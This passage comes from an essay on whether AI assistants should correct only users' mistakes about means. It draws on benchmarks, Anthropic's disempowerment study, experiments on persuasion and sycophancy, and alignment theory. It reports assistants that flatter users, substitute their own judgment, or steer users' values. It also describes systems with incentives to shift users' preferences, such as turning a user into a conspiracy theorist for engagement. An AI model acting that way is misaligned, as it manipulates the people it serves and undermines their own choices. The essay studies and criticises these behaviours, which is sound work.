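The misinformation test is weak in a different way, because the error need not matter to anything the user wants. Ana needs to know that her programme is unaccredited, but she may not care that an article she pasted in gives the wrong year for the first heart transplant. A model that doesn't mention the wrong year loses points, even though it hasn't left her with a mistake about means.

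Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation. A model that has learned to look after people's interests may be more inclined to argue for the money, but the scores alone can't confirm that. Anthropic published its current constitution after these tests, so the tests don't show how well it works.

Each test also consists of a single message and a single reply, so it can't show what a model would do if the conversation continued. A good adviser might say, "That one costs £71 more, are you sure?" and start on the paperwork as soon as the man said yes. After one reply, he looks much like an adviser who would keep pressing the point. And a model that accepts an odd value in its first reply might still pressure the user to give it up over the next twenty.

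Sturgeon and colleagues call their benchmark a diagnostic tool rather than a leaderboard, and they accept that people disagree about what agency is. They compared the grades given by four leading models with each other, and some of those grades with the judgments of 468 people. The early models' handling of major decisions was more encouraging than the average scores. When imaginary users asked a model to make such a decision for them, such as whether to quit a job, the early models consistently handed it back, so the team had to add reasons why the model should decide, such as the user's stress, to make the test hard enough.

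Developers have since replaced these models. In March 2026, OpenAI released tests that cover as many statements in its Model Spec as possible, with a few examples for each. Its newer models complied better than its older ones, and OpenAI thinks most of the improvement is real, although a little of it comes from judging old models by new rules. The improvement is for the Spec as a whole, so a newer model could still be no better at respecting an unusual end.

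### What happens in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, using software that summarises conversations so that researchers don't have to read them. They looked for three ways in which a conversation might leave someone less able to run their own life, and illustrated them with the example of a woman deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. The table also gives the rates of severe cases, taken from Anthropic's summary of the study.

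| | How it could happen to the woman | What the researchers looked for | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | She comes to think the forest is degraded scrubland | Conversations that could lead someone to false beliefs | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | She knows what the forest is, but gives in to pressure to put economic needs first | Users who hand moral judgments to the assistant | About 1 in 2,100 |
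| Actions | She values the forest, but the comment she has an AI write for her does not express this | Users who hand over decisions or actions that depend on their values | About 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but a rate of one in 2,100 conversations would still mean nearly 4,800 cases in every ten million. They are more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health than in technical ones. Roughly one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and vulnerable users were more at risk.

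This study separates beliefs from values more clearly than HumanAgencyBench does. The woman in the first row has a false belief, which a photograph of the forest might correct. In the second row, she has her facts right but may have lost an end, or at least become less attached to it.

But the researchers could see only conversations, not what users valued before or afterwards, so they rated each conversation's potential to cause harm and did not measure whether users lost any ends. For value judgments, this meant checking whether users let the assistant judge for them. For example, Claude sometimes called a person in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship, without asking what the user cared about. A woman who leaves her boyfriend after such a verdict may still want what she wanted before, to be with somebody kind. If the verdict was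 wrong, Claude misled her about her boyfriend rather than about what to want.

Sharma and colleagues are concerned with whether people end up with false beliefs, with value judgments that aren't really their own, or with actions that don't fit their values. They don't think deferring to an assistant is always a problem, since children defer to their parents and adults sometimes choose to let somebody else decide. Nor do they object when people lose skills they no longer need, such as navigating by the stars. But they hold that each person has to discover their own values, and that an AI that substitutes its judgment for a person's risks disempowering them, even with good intentions.

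Some users asked Claude for complete romantic messages, with emojis and instructions about when to send them, often over fifty or a hundred exchanges. Some users who sent messages Claude had written later expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me". This is better evidence of harm than a researcher's rating, because these users judged the result by their own standards.

Most users gave no such sign. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got more thumbs-up than average. Designers who train a model on approval may therefore teach it to take over people's judgments. Sharma and colleagues also tested a system that Anthropic's developers might use to score replies during training. Although it had been trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes gave the higher score to the more disempowering reply. The researchers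 allow that people may like to defer, in which case their approval would be sincere and not a mistake.

The rated conversations also showed more of these problems in late 2025 than in late 2024, with most of the rise after May 2025. The cause is unclear. People may have come to trust AI more, or different people may have started sending in ratings.

The study is probably better at detecting dependence than steering, because a user who writes "you know better than me" is easy to spot. If an assistant answered Ana's questions about surgery truthfully but always put the worst nights first, the conversation would look ordinary.

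### When the AI tries to persuade

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. A version of GPT-4, told to persuade them otherwise, then argued against that evidence over three rounds. People's confidence in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated all but one true.

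This experiment measured beliefs, so the participants may have cared about honest government both before and after, and changed their minds only about whether officials had faked the Moon landings. In later work, the same researchers varied the model's instructions and found that it had little effect when told to persuade without facts and evidence.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports much larger experiments on political attitudes. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 issues, and rated their agreement with a statement about it from 0 to 100. Of the several strategies tested, the most persuasive was to have the model supply as many facts and as much evidence as possible. Telling it to appeal to the person's moral values worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive. Models that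 made more factual claims were generally more persuasive, and training models specifically for persuasion could raise their effect by about half.

A person's attitude to a policy can depend on their ends or on their beliefs about how to achieve them. Suppose a man supports a rent cap because he wants poor tenants to have somewhere to live. If a model convinces him that the cap would reduce the number of flats, his rating of the policy may fall from 80 to 40 while his concern for tenants stays the same. Since facts accounted for most of the persuasion, many of the changes in ratings were probably like this one, but we can't tell from the ratings how many.

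In the experiments, the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A model that makes many claims has more chances to get something wrong, and it may keep making them after it has run out of good evidence. If a false claim persuaded the man to drop the rent cap, an assistant that argued only about means could have misled him as badly as one that attacked his ends.

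Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues*, found something similar in experiments before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Models changed some people's preferences between candidates, but had much less effect when the researchers prevented the models from using facts. Most people vote for a candidate in order to get something else, so a preference for a candidate is less of an end than it may seem.

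Experiments on moral advice come closer to users' ends. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermeier and Uhl, 2023) examines advice on whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT had argued for both answers on different occasions. In the study, 767 Americans each read one of these arguments and gave their own judgment. They tended to follow the advice, even if they knew it came from a chatbot, and most said they would have given the same answer without it.

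Participants made these moral judgments about imaginary strangers within minutes, and they could decide that the sacrifice was right without acquiring a new aim. The result mainly suggests that people's own accounts are a poor guide to whether an AI has influenced them, which is a problem for any assistant that tries to detect steering by asking its users.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) studied conflicts from people's own lives and found that 11 models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some people got replies from an AI that took their side and others from one that didn't. Those whose side the AI took became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They also rated the AI's replies as better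 and trusted it more.

Here, people changed how they judged themselves and what they intended to do. A woman who no longer plans to apologise to her sister may have stopped wanting to be close to her, or she may want that as much as ever and think it is her sister's turn to ring. The second seems more likely after a single conversation, although a year of such conversations might well weaken her wish to be close.

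Luettgau and colleagues (2025) followed people for longer in *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*. They had 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, some about their health, careers or relationships and others about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about three-quarters of those who had received personal advice said they had followed it, but their wellbeing was no better than that of those who had talked about hobbies. The researchers measured what people did and how they felt, not what they wanted for its own sake. A woman who applied for a nursing course would count as having followed the advice whether the AI had told her about a vacancy or talked her out of a career in surgery.

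## Where can an assistant safely correct only means-end mistakes?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic uses the means-only rule, so nobody knows how people would fare with an assistant that followed it. But one can work out roughly what it would do:

1. Find out what end the user has stated, and ask if it isn't clear.
2. Identify the beliefs that connect the user's plan to that end, and check them.
3. Correct any that are false, and show the user the evidence.
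4. Leave the choice to the user.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) contains a simple example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks a friend for that box, but the friend knows the diamond is in box B. The friend could tell Fred to ask for box B, let him look inside both boxes, hand him box B, or secretly move the diamond into box A. None of these changes what Fred wants, but only the first two fit the procedure. If the friend secretly moves the diamond, Fred gets it but still thinks he guessed right.

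Yudkowsky gives several explanations of why handing Fred box A wouldn't help him. One is that Fred would have been happier with box B. Another is that Fred wanted the box with the diamond in it, and chose A only because he guessed the diamond was there. The second explanation fits the means-only rule, but the first goes further than the rule allows, since an adviser could use it to justify talking Ana into nursing.

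### The case for the rule

Users can check corrections about means. Fred can open the boxes, and Ana can look up her programme on the licensing board's list. If the assistant is wrong, she can find out before she acts. She couldn't use a list like that to check whether nursing is a better thing to want.

Users can also judge these corrections by standards they held before the conversation began. Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain to someone what a better-informed version of him would want. At a short distance, he would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At a medium distance, he would need a long education first, and at a long distance he could not understand the answer. Corrections about means are usually short-distance. If an adviser talks Ana into nursing, she may approve afterwards, but her approval is weak evidence that the adviser was right. Arbital's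 *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* describes a pill that makes people think murder is right. Everyone who takes the pill will approve afterwards, but nobody should take it on the grounds that murder will then be right.

The rule would also limit one developer's influence on what large numbers of people value. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one that its models should pursue autonomously. If an assistant gives careers advice to a million people and moves one in fifty from surgery to nursing, it has moved 20,000 people. They may thank it for the advice, as may the driver whom an assistant talks out of a scenic route.

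### Four problems

An assistant can steer people while correcting only their mistakes about means. Suppose Ana thinks that 80% of candidates pass the entrance exam and that she can sit it once. In fact 70% pass, but she can sit it twice. If she is an average candidate and the two attempts are independent, her chance of passing is:

1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91

An assistant that corrects both beliefs raises her estimate from 80% to 91%, but one that corrects only the pass rate lowers it to 70%. The second assistant has replaced a false belief with a true one, but her estimate is further from the truth, and she might give up on surgery. This is a serious worry because supplying facts worked better than the other strategies in the experiments on political persuasion.

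The best reply is that an assistant should choose facts by how much they matter to the user's end, whichever option they favor. It could estimate Ana's chances itself and check whether the conversation brought her estimate closer to its own. It should also treat rival options alike, as with histories of desires. This is workable for an exam, but less so when Ana has many ends, because the assistant must then decide which ones to count.

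Another problem is that facts about an end can change it. If Ana asks what surgeons do all day, an honest answer may put her off becoming one. One can reply that the rule restricts only what the assistant tries to bring about, so it allows a truthful answer even if that answer changes her mind. The assistant should answer as fully as it would if it expected her to stay keen, and let her draw the conclusion. That seems right when she asks. But if she doesn't ask, the rule gives the assistant no reason to describe the job, and she might train for years for work she would have rejected after one good description.

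Ends can also be vague or in conflict. *Constructive Alignment* describes someone who works more to support his family until the work itself undermines his commitment to them. An assistant can point this out without a theory of what families need, because the income was a means. But if he also loves the work, he has two ends, and the assistant has to ask what matters to him. The paper recommends that a system preserve a person's future options when it is unsure what they want. For example, it could help Ana apply for two courses and choose between them in the spring. This is good advice for a few months, but a career such as surgery eventually requires giving up other options.

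The rule works worst for ends that an assistant shouldn't serve at all. Suppose a man wants to frighten his former wife and has her old address. An assistant that mechanically followed the four steps would give him the new one. If a user says he wants to kill himself, the assistant shouldn't correct his beliefs about how to do it. It should urge him to contact emergency services and somebody he trusts.

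A defender of the rule can say that it applies only once other limits have established that the assistant should help with the end. This answers the objection, but someone, usually the developer, has to set those limits. The developer's values then still affect users, though a short list of prohibitions leaves people much freer than a general policy of improving their ends.

Milder crises are harder to judge. A woman whose husband died last week wants to sell their house by Friday. She may have good reasons and may still want to sell in a year. The assistant can tell her that a quick sale will probably lower the price, and ask whether the sale could wait. If she says no, it is hard to say how long the assistant should keep asking.

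### Which tasks suit the rule

The rule works best when the user has stated the end, is settled about it, and can judge the means separately from it. Users are settled about an end if they know roughly what it involves and would probably name it again tomorrow. They can judge the means separately if they can tell whether the means worked without first deciding what was worth wanting.

| Task | Stated? | Settled? | Separable from the means? |
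|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging a program or filing a tax return | Usually | Usually | Yes, mostly |
| Choosing a treatment or a career | Roughly | Often not until the person knows more | Partly, because the person has to live with the means |
| Deciding a question of faith, politics or morality | Often the end is what they are asking about | For some people, very | Rarely, because people disagree about what success would be |

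*Constructive Alignment* argues that the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so an assistant that remembers Ana and talks to her for a year needs stronger safeguards than one that answers a single question.

### A missing December

A woman's program adds up her shop's sales for the year, and the total is too low. She thinks the December file isn't loading and asks an assistant to help her rewrite the code that loads it. The assistant runs the program and finds that all twelve files load, but the loop that adds them up stops after eleven. It shows her both results and suggests changing one number.

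She can test this in a few seconds. Rewriting the code would have taken an afternoon and left the total wrong. If she still wants to rewrite it because it is ugly, the assistant should help, since she now knows that the rewrite won't fix the total.

The assistant also notices that the total includes orders customers later returned. It can't tell from the code whether she wants sales before or after refunds, so it asks. A small question about ends can therefore come up even in debugging, but she can answer this one with one word.

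Tax returns are similar. Most people want to pay what they owe and no more, and an assistant can check a claim against the rules. But a man who leaves out a doubtful deduction because he would hate an audit hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The assistant can tell him how much the deduction could save him, and then file the return without it.

### Ana's application

Ana's case starts out much like debugging. She asks for help with her application to the unaccredited programme, and the assistant tells her that the licensing board won't accept the programme's graduates. It shows her the board's list and asks what she can afford before suggesting another programme.

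Ana then asks whether surgeons get to know their patients. The assistant says this depends on the branch of surgery, and describes one where they often do and one where they rarely do. Ana says perhaps she should be a family doctor instead.

An eager assistant could now do some harm by listing training places for family doctors, because that would treat one remark as a settled end. It would do better to mention that she wanted to be a surgeon ten minutes ago and ask whether she would like time to think. It could add that applications for surgery close on Friday and that she can withdraw hers later. Applying keeps both careers open, and she would learn more from a week on the wards than from the assistant.

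Choosing a treatment is often like this, except that a patient may have less time and be unable to reverse the decision. An assistant can safely correct a heart patient's belief that a stent will prolong his life, but it can't tell him in the same way whether to accept slower thinking in return for less pain.

### A baptism

A woman who grew up Catholic and no longer goes to Mass asks whether she should have her son baptised. She wants to do right by him. She also thinks her parish will refuse unless both parents attend every week, but its website says otherwise.

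The assistant can correct her about the parish. But the more important belief connecting baptism to her end is that baptism does the child some good. The Catholic Church teaches that it frees him from original sin. If this is true, it is a means-end fact that matters greatly to her, and if it is false, she may be about to make a promise she doesn't believe in without getting that benefit for him. The second step of the procedure is to check this belief, but the assistant has no way to do so that both Catholics and atheists would accept.

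The assistant could say what the Church teaches without saying whether the teaching is true, and ask what she hopes the baptism will do. If she mainly wants to please her parents or give her son a place in a community, it can discuss whether a baptism would achieve that. If she wants to know whether God exists, it can explain the main arguments on both sides. The means-only rule is little help here, because she hasn't decided what would count as doing right by her son.

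Politics and morality raise the same difficulty to different degrees. Someone who wants lower rents can learn from evidence roughly what a rent cap would do, but how much tenants' interests should count against landlords' is a question about ends.

### Asking permission first

The rule doesn't cover facts the user hasn't asked for, so the assistant could ask permission before sharing them. It could say to Ana, "Would you like to hear what surgeons say about the job, or shall we just finish the application?" Ana can then decide whether to risk losing her enthusiasm, and she can't later complain that the assistant hid anything.

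But the question itself can be informative. Suppose surgeons' accounts are as likely to be encouraging as discouraging, and the assistant asks in 80% of the discouraging cases and 20% of the encouraging ones. If Ana knows this, being asked should raise her probability of bad news from 50% to 80% before she has agreed to hear anything.

The assistant can avoid this by asking everyone, at the start, whether they want only a check of the plan or also an account of what it would be like to carry it out. Ana can then answer before any particular fact is at stake. People may tire of the question and agree without reading it, as they do with cookie notices, so the assistant should probably ask it only for large decisions. For those, asking early seems clearly better than the bare rule.

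### Advice from the user's own principles

*The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposed software that would give moral advice based on principles the user supplies. Someone who cares about the environment may not know what material her cup is made of, or whether the waste from the nearest bin is recycled. The software would look up these facts and recommend where to throw the cup away. It could likewise choose eggs for someone who cares about hens, or a restaurant that pays its staff properly. All its advice would have the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this".

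In the cup example, this is the means-only rule applied to a moral end. For people who can't state their principles, Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that the software ask what they think appropriate in various circumstances, work out a set of rules from the answers, and store them. This might help such a user, but she might care about fair trade when choosing a restaurant and not when buying a birthday present, so the software would have to keep checking that its rules still matched her views.

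They suggest that experts could prepare versions for particular moralities, such as a Catholic version for people who want to be good Catholics but don't know what that requires. The Catholic version could tell the mother what to do about baptism if she had decided to follow the Church. She hasn't decided that, so it would answer a different question from the one she asked.

The adviser could also change people's ends by following them faithfully. If a user says that she wants to help others as effectively and impartially as possible, the adviser may tell her to give most of her income to charity. She might accept this as her duty, decide to give less, or stop being a utilitarian. Giubilini and Savulescu welcome this, because it would help people reconcile their principles with their judgments about particular cases. Such a change seems acceptable, since she learns what her own principle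 implies and revises her views herself.

However, they would also let the adviser suggest other values, or use personal stories and games to encourage empathy, and ideally it would act as a moral adviser "and perhaps even persuader". An adviser that did this would no longer be working only from the user's principles. They don't think relativism is defensible, and see an adviser that starts from the user's own views as a first step away from it.

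They propose dealing with harmful ends through "moral filters" chosen by experts, such as a ban on advising people to kill or steal. They accept that the adviser would then be no use in the rare cases where stealing is right, for instance to save someone from starving. A bigger problem is that harmful requests often look harmless. The man who wants to frighten his former wife asks only for an address, so the filter would have to depend on why he wants it.

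*Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports the criticism that such advisers assume stable principles, although people's values change with their experiences and their company. Some scholars would prefer an adviser that asks questions and challenges assumptions. More recent work has moved in this direction. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes proposals for advisers that identify moral dilemmas and present them to the user. Such an adviser would suit the mother better than a list of rules, but it would be steering her if it questioned only her reasons for baptism and never her reasons against it.

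### A budget for influence

*Constructive Alignment* would allow an AI system to influence what people want, within limits. It compares a person's expected preferences at each time *t* with what they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. If gap(t) is the distance between the two, then:

Σ gap(t) ≤ B, and gap(t) ≤ δ at every t

B is a total budget for influence and δ is a cap on the gap at any one time.

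Suppose Ana's desire for surgery would have stayed at 80 out of 100, but a conversation permanently lowers it to 76. If we measure it weekly, the gap of 4 uses up a budget of 40 in ten weeks, even if the assistant never mentions surgery again. A drop of 20 that lasts only one week uses half the budget. So the budget mainly limits lasting influence, which seems sensible.

The cap works less well. As written, it limits how far Ana can ever be from where she would have been, however slowly she gets there, although the paper presents it as a limit on the speed of change. The formula also compares averages, so it would show no gap if an assistant were equally likely to leave her at 60 or at 100, which still average 80.

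More importantly, neither limit depends on how the change happened. An accurate description of a surgeon's week uses up as much of the budget as a month of flattery with the same effect. The paper separately requires that a system not increase the error in factual beliefs that affect people's preferences. The system may also reduce such errors where the evidence is reliable. This requirement covers factual error but not moral disagreement, so it would apply to the parish's rules but not to what the mother owes her son.

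In the exam example, whether the assistant meets the requirement depends on which beliefs we count. Correcting only the pass rate makes that belief more accurate, and it breaks the requirement only if we also count Ana's estimate of her overall chances.

The paper concedes that a baseline of no intervention is a poor standard where existing preferences involve addiction, violence or discrimination, because people may need intervention to regain control of their lives. It also doesn't specify how large the budget should be. These limits may therefore be more useful to a developer auditing thousands of conversations than to an assistant in the middle of one. If users' career plans shifted towards nursing much faster than those of similar people without the assistant, the developer would have reason to investigate.

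### What Fred would want

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, goes far beyond correcting means. A superintelligent AI should start from what humankind would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. It would act where these wishes agreed, and leave options open where they depended on decisions people had not yet made.

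The example of Fred's diamond needs only the "knew more" part. In another example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he wants to stop Steve from hurting people. He actually hates Steve, but he believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill and hopes to become a better person. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that can see this in Fred's mind and predict that he would be horrified at himself if his hatred faded. The AI would conclude that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve. Fred has made no mistake about how to kill Steve, so the AI's conclusion is a judgment about the end Fred is pursuing.

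Arbital divides the process into knowing more facts, considering more arguments, and understanding and controlling oneself better. It excludes anything that changes people's minds without being a valid argument, such as a pattern of pixels that hacks the brain. Each person's own standards are supposed to determine which arguments are valid. This test is reasonable for the pixels but less helpful for an eloquent nurse, because the nurse's listeners may not know whether they regard eloquence as an argument.

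Yudkowsky did not mean ordinary helpers to work like this. He thought that in everyday life, a person shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". His reasons were that people extrapolate unreliably and are too ready to interfere in someone else's life for that person's own good. Current assistants seem to have both faults, judging by their low average scores in HumanAgencyBench, so his advice is a good argument for a rule close to the means-only rule.

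But Yudkowsky did not think a warning was enough from a genie. If a genie warned Fred that his wish was dangerous, then granted it because Fred told it to stop arguing, Yudkowsky saw little moral difference between that and shooting him. An assistant that can only talk is more like a friend, but one that can move money, send messages and sign contracts is a little more like a genie, so leaving the choice to the user is a less complete answer for it.

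Yudkowsky also suggested that predictions about people's distant wishes should count for more as warnings than as instructions. An assistant could adopt this without the rest of his theory. A prediction that Ana will regret giving up surgery would be a reason to ask her to wait a day, but not to keep her application open against her instructions.

### Serving an end that the conversation has changed

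Suppose Ana wanted to be a surgeon at the start of the conversation and now wants to be a family doctor. The assistant could serve her original end or her current one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) shows that either policy can go badly wrong if a system always follows it.

They imagine Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy videos. At first he hates the videos, so showing him one scores −100. Once he is a convert, each further video scores +100. If doing nothing scores 0, three videos in a row score:

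−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

A system that always goes by Bob's current preferences will therefore convert him, and it gains more from doing so the more time it has. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on engagement have this kind of incentive.

Serving Bob's original preferences would protect him unless he was already a conspiracy theorist, in which case the system would keep showing him the videos forever. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that served the initial preferences of a user called Charlie might encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that he would otherwise have come to question.

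Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences count. All eight either permit influence that people may not want or are so cautious that the system often does nothing. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same influence may seem desirable with a different story behind the same numbers. Ana, for example, might dread her first operations and come to love the work, with exactly the same scores as Bob. So we can't judge whether a change was good from the scores alone, and we need to know how it came about.

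Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, asks which life is better for someone whose preferences depend on the life she chooses. His example is a philosopher who could take a job in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and would come to prefer whichever life he picked. The table applies one of Bykvist's sets of numbers to Ana.

| | Attitude to life as a surgeon | Attitude to life as a family doctor |
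|---|---|---|
| If she becomes a surgeon | 0 | −2 |
| If she becomes a family doctor | 6 | 8 |

Telling Ana all this may not settle the matter. Some people want a career only if they will go on wanting it, and they would probably change their minds. But Bykvist observes that people usually hold ideals without that condition. A man who wants to be honest wants to be honest even in a future where he has stopped caring about honesty. If surgery is an ideal like this for Ana, she could know that she would be happier as a family doctor and still want to be a surgeon.

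Bykvist's solution is to compare how much she would favour each life while living it. The comparison is between 0 and 8, so life as a family doctor is better for her. This may be a good account of well-being, but it would be dangerous as an instruction to an assistant, which could justify almost any steering by making people pleased enough with the result. Bykvist partly guards against this by assuming that the attitudes are already rational, autonomous and authentic, which the assistant would have to establish before using his numbers.

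*Constructive Alignment* has a similar weakness where it judges an interaction by whether the person endorses it at the end. The interaction may have produced that endorsement, so the paper needs its separate limits on influence.

A workable policy might be for the assistant to serve Ana's present end if she came to it in a way she would have accepted beforehand. She probably would have accepted changing her mind after asking what the work was like and getting a balanced answer. She probably wouldn't have accepted the assistant mentioning the bad nights until she gave in, and in that case it should tell her what it left out before it does anything else. It could also take easily reversed steps toward the new end at once, such as finding her a family doctor to talk to, but wait a few days before withdrawing an application she can't resubmit.

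This policy helps less when someone has told the assistant in advance how to treat their later requests. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her some fast food. The assistant has not persuaded her of anything, and she has presumably learned nothing new about fast food. It could remind her of what she said and suggest that she wait an hour. If she still wants the food then, it will have to disobey one of her two instructions.
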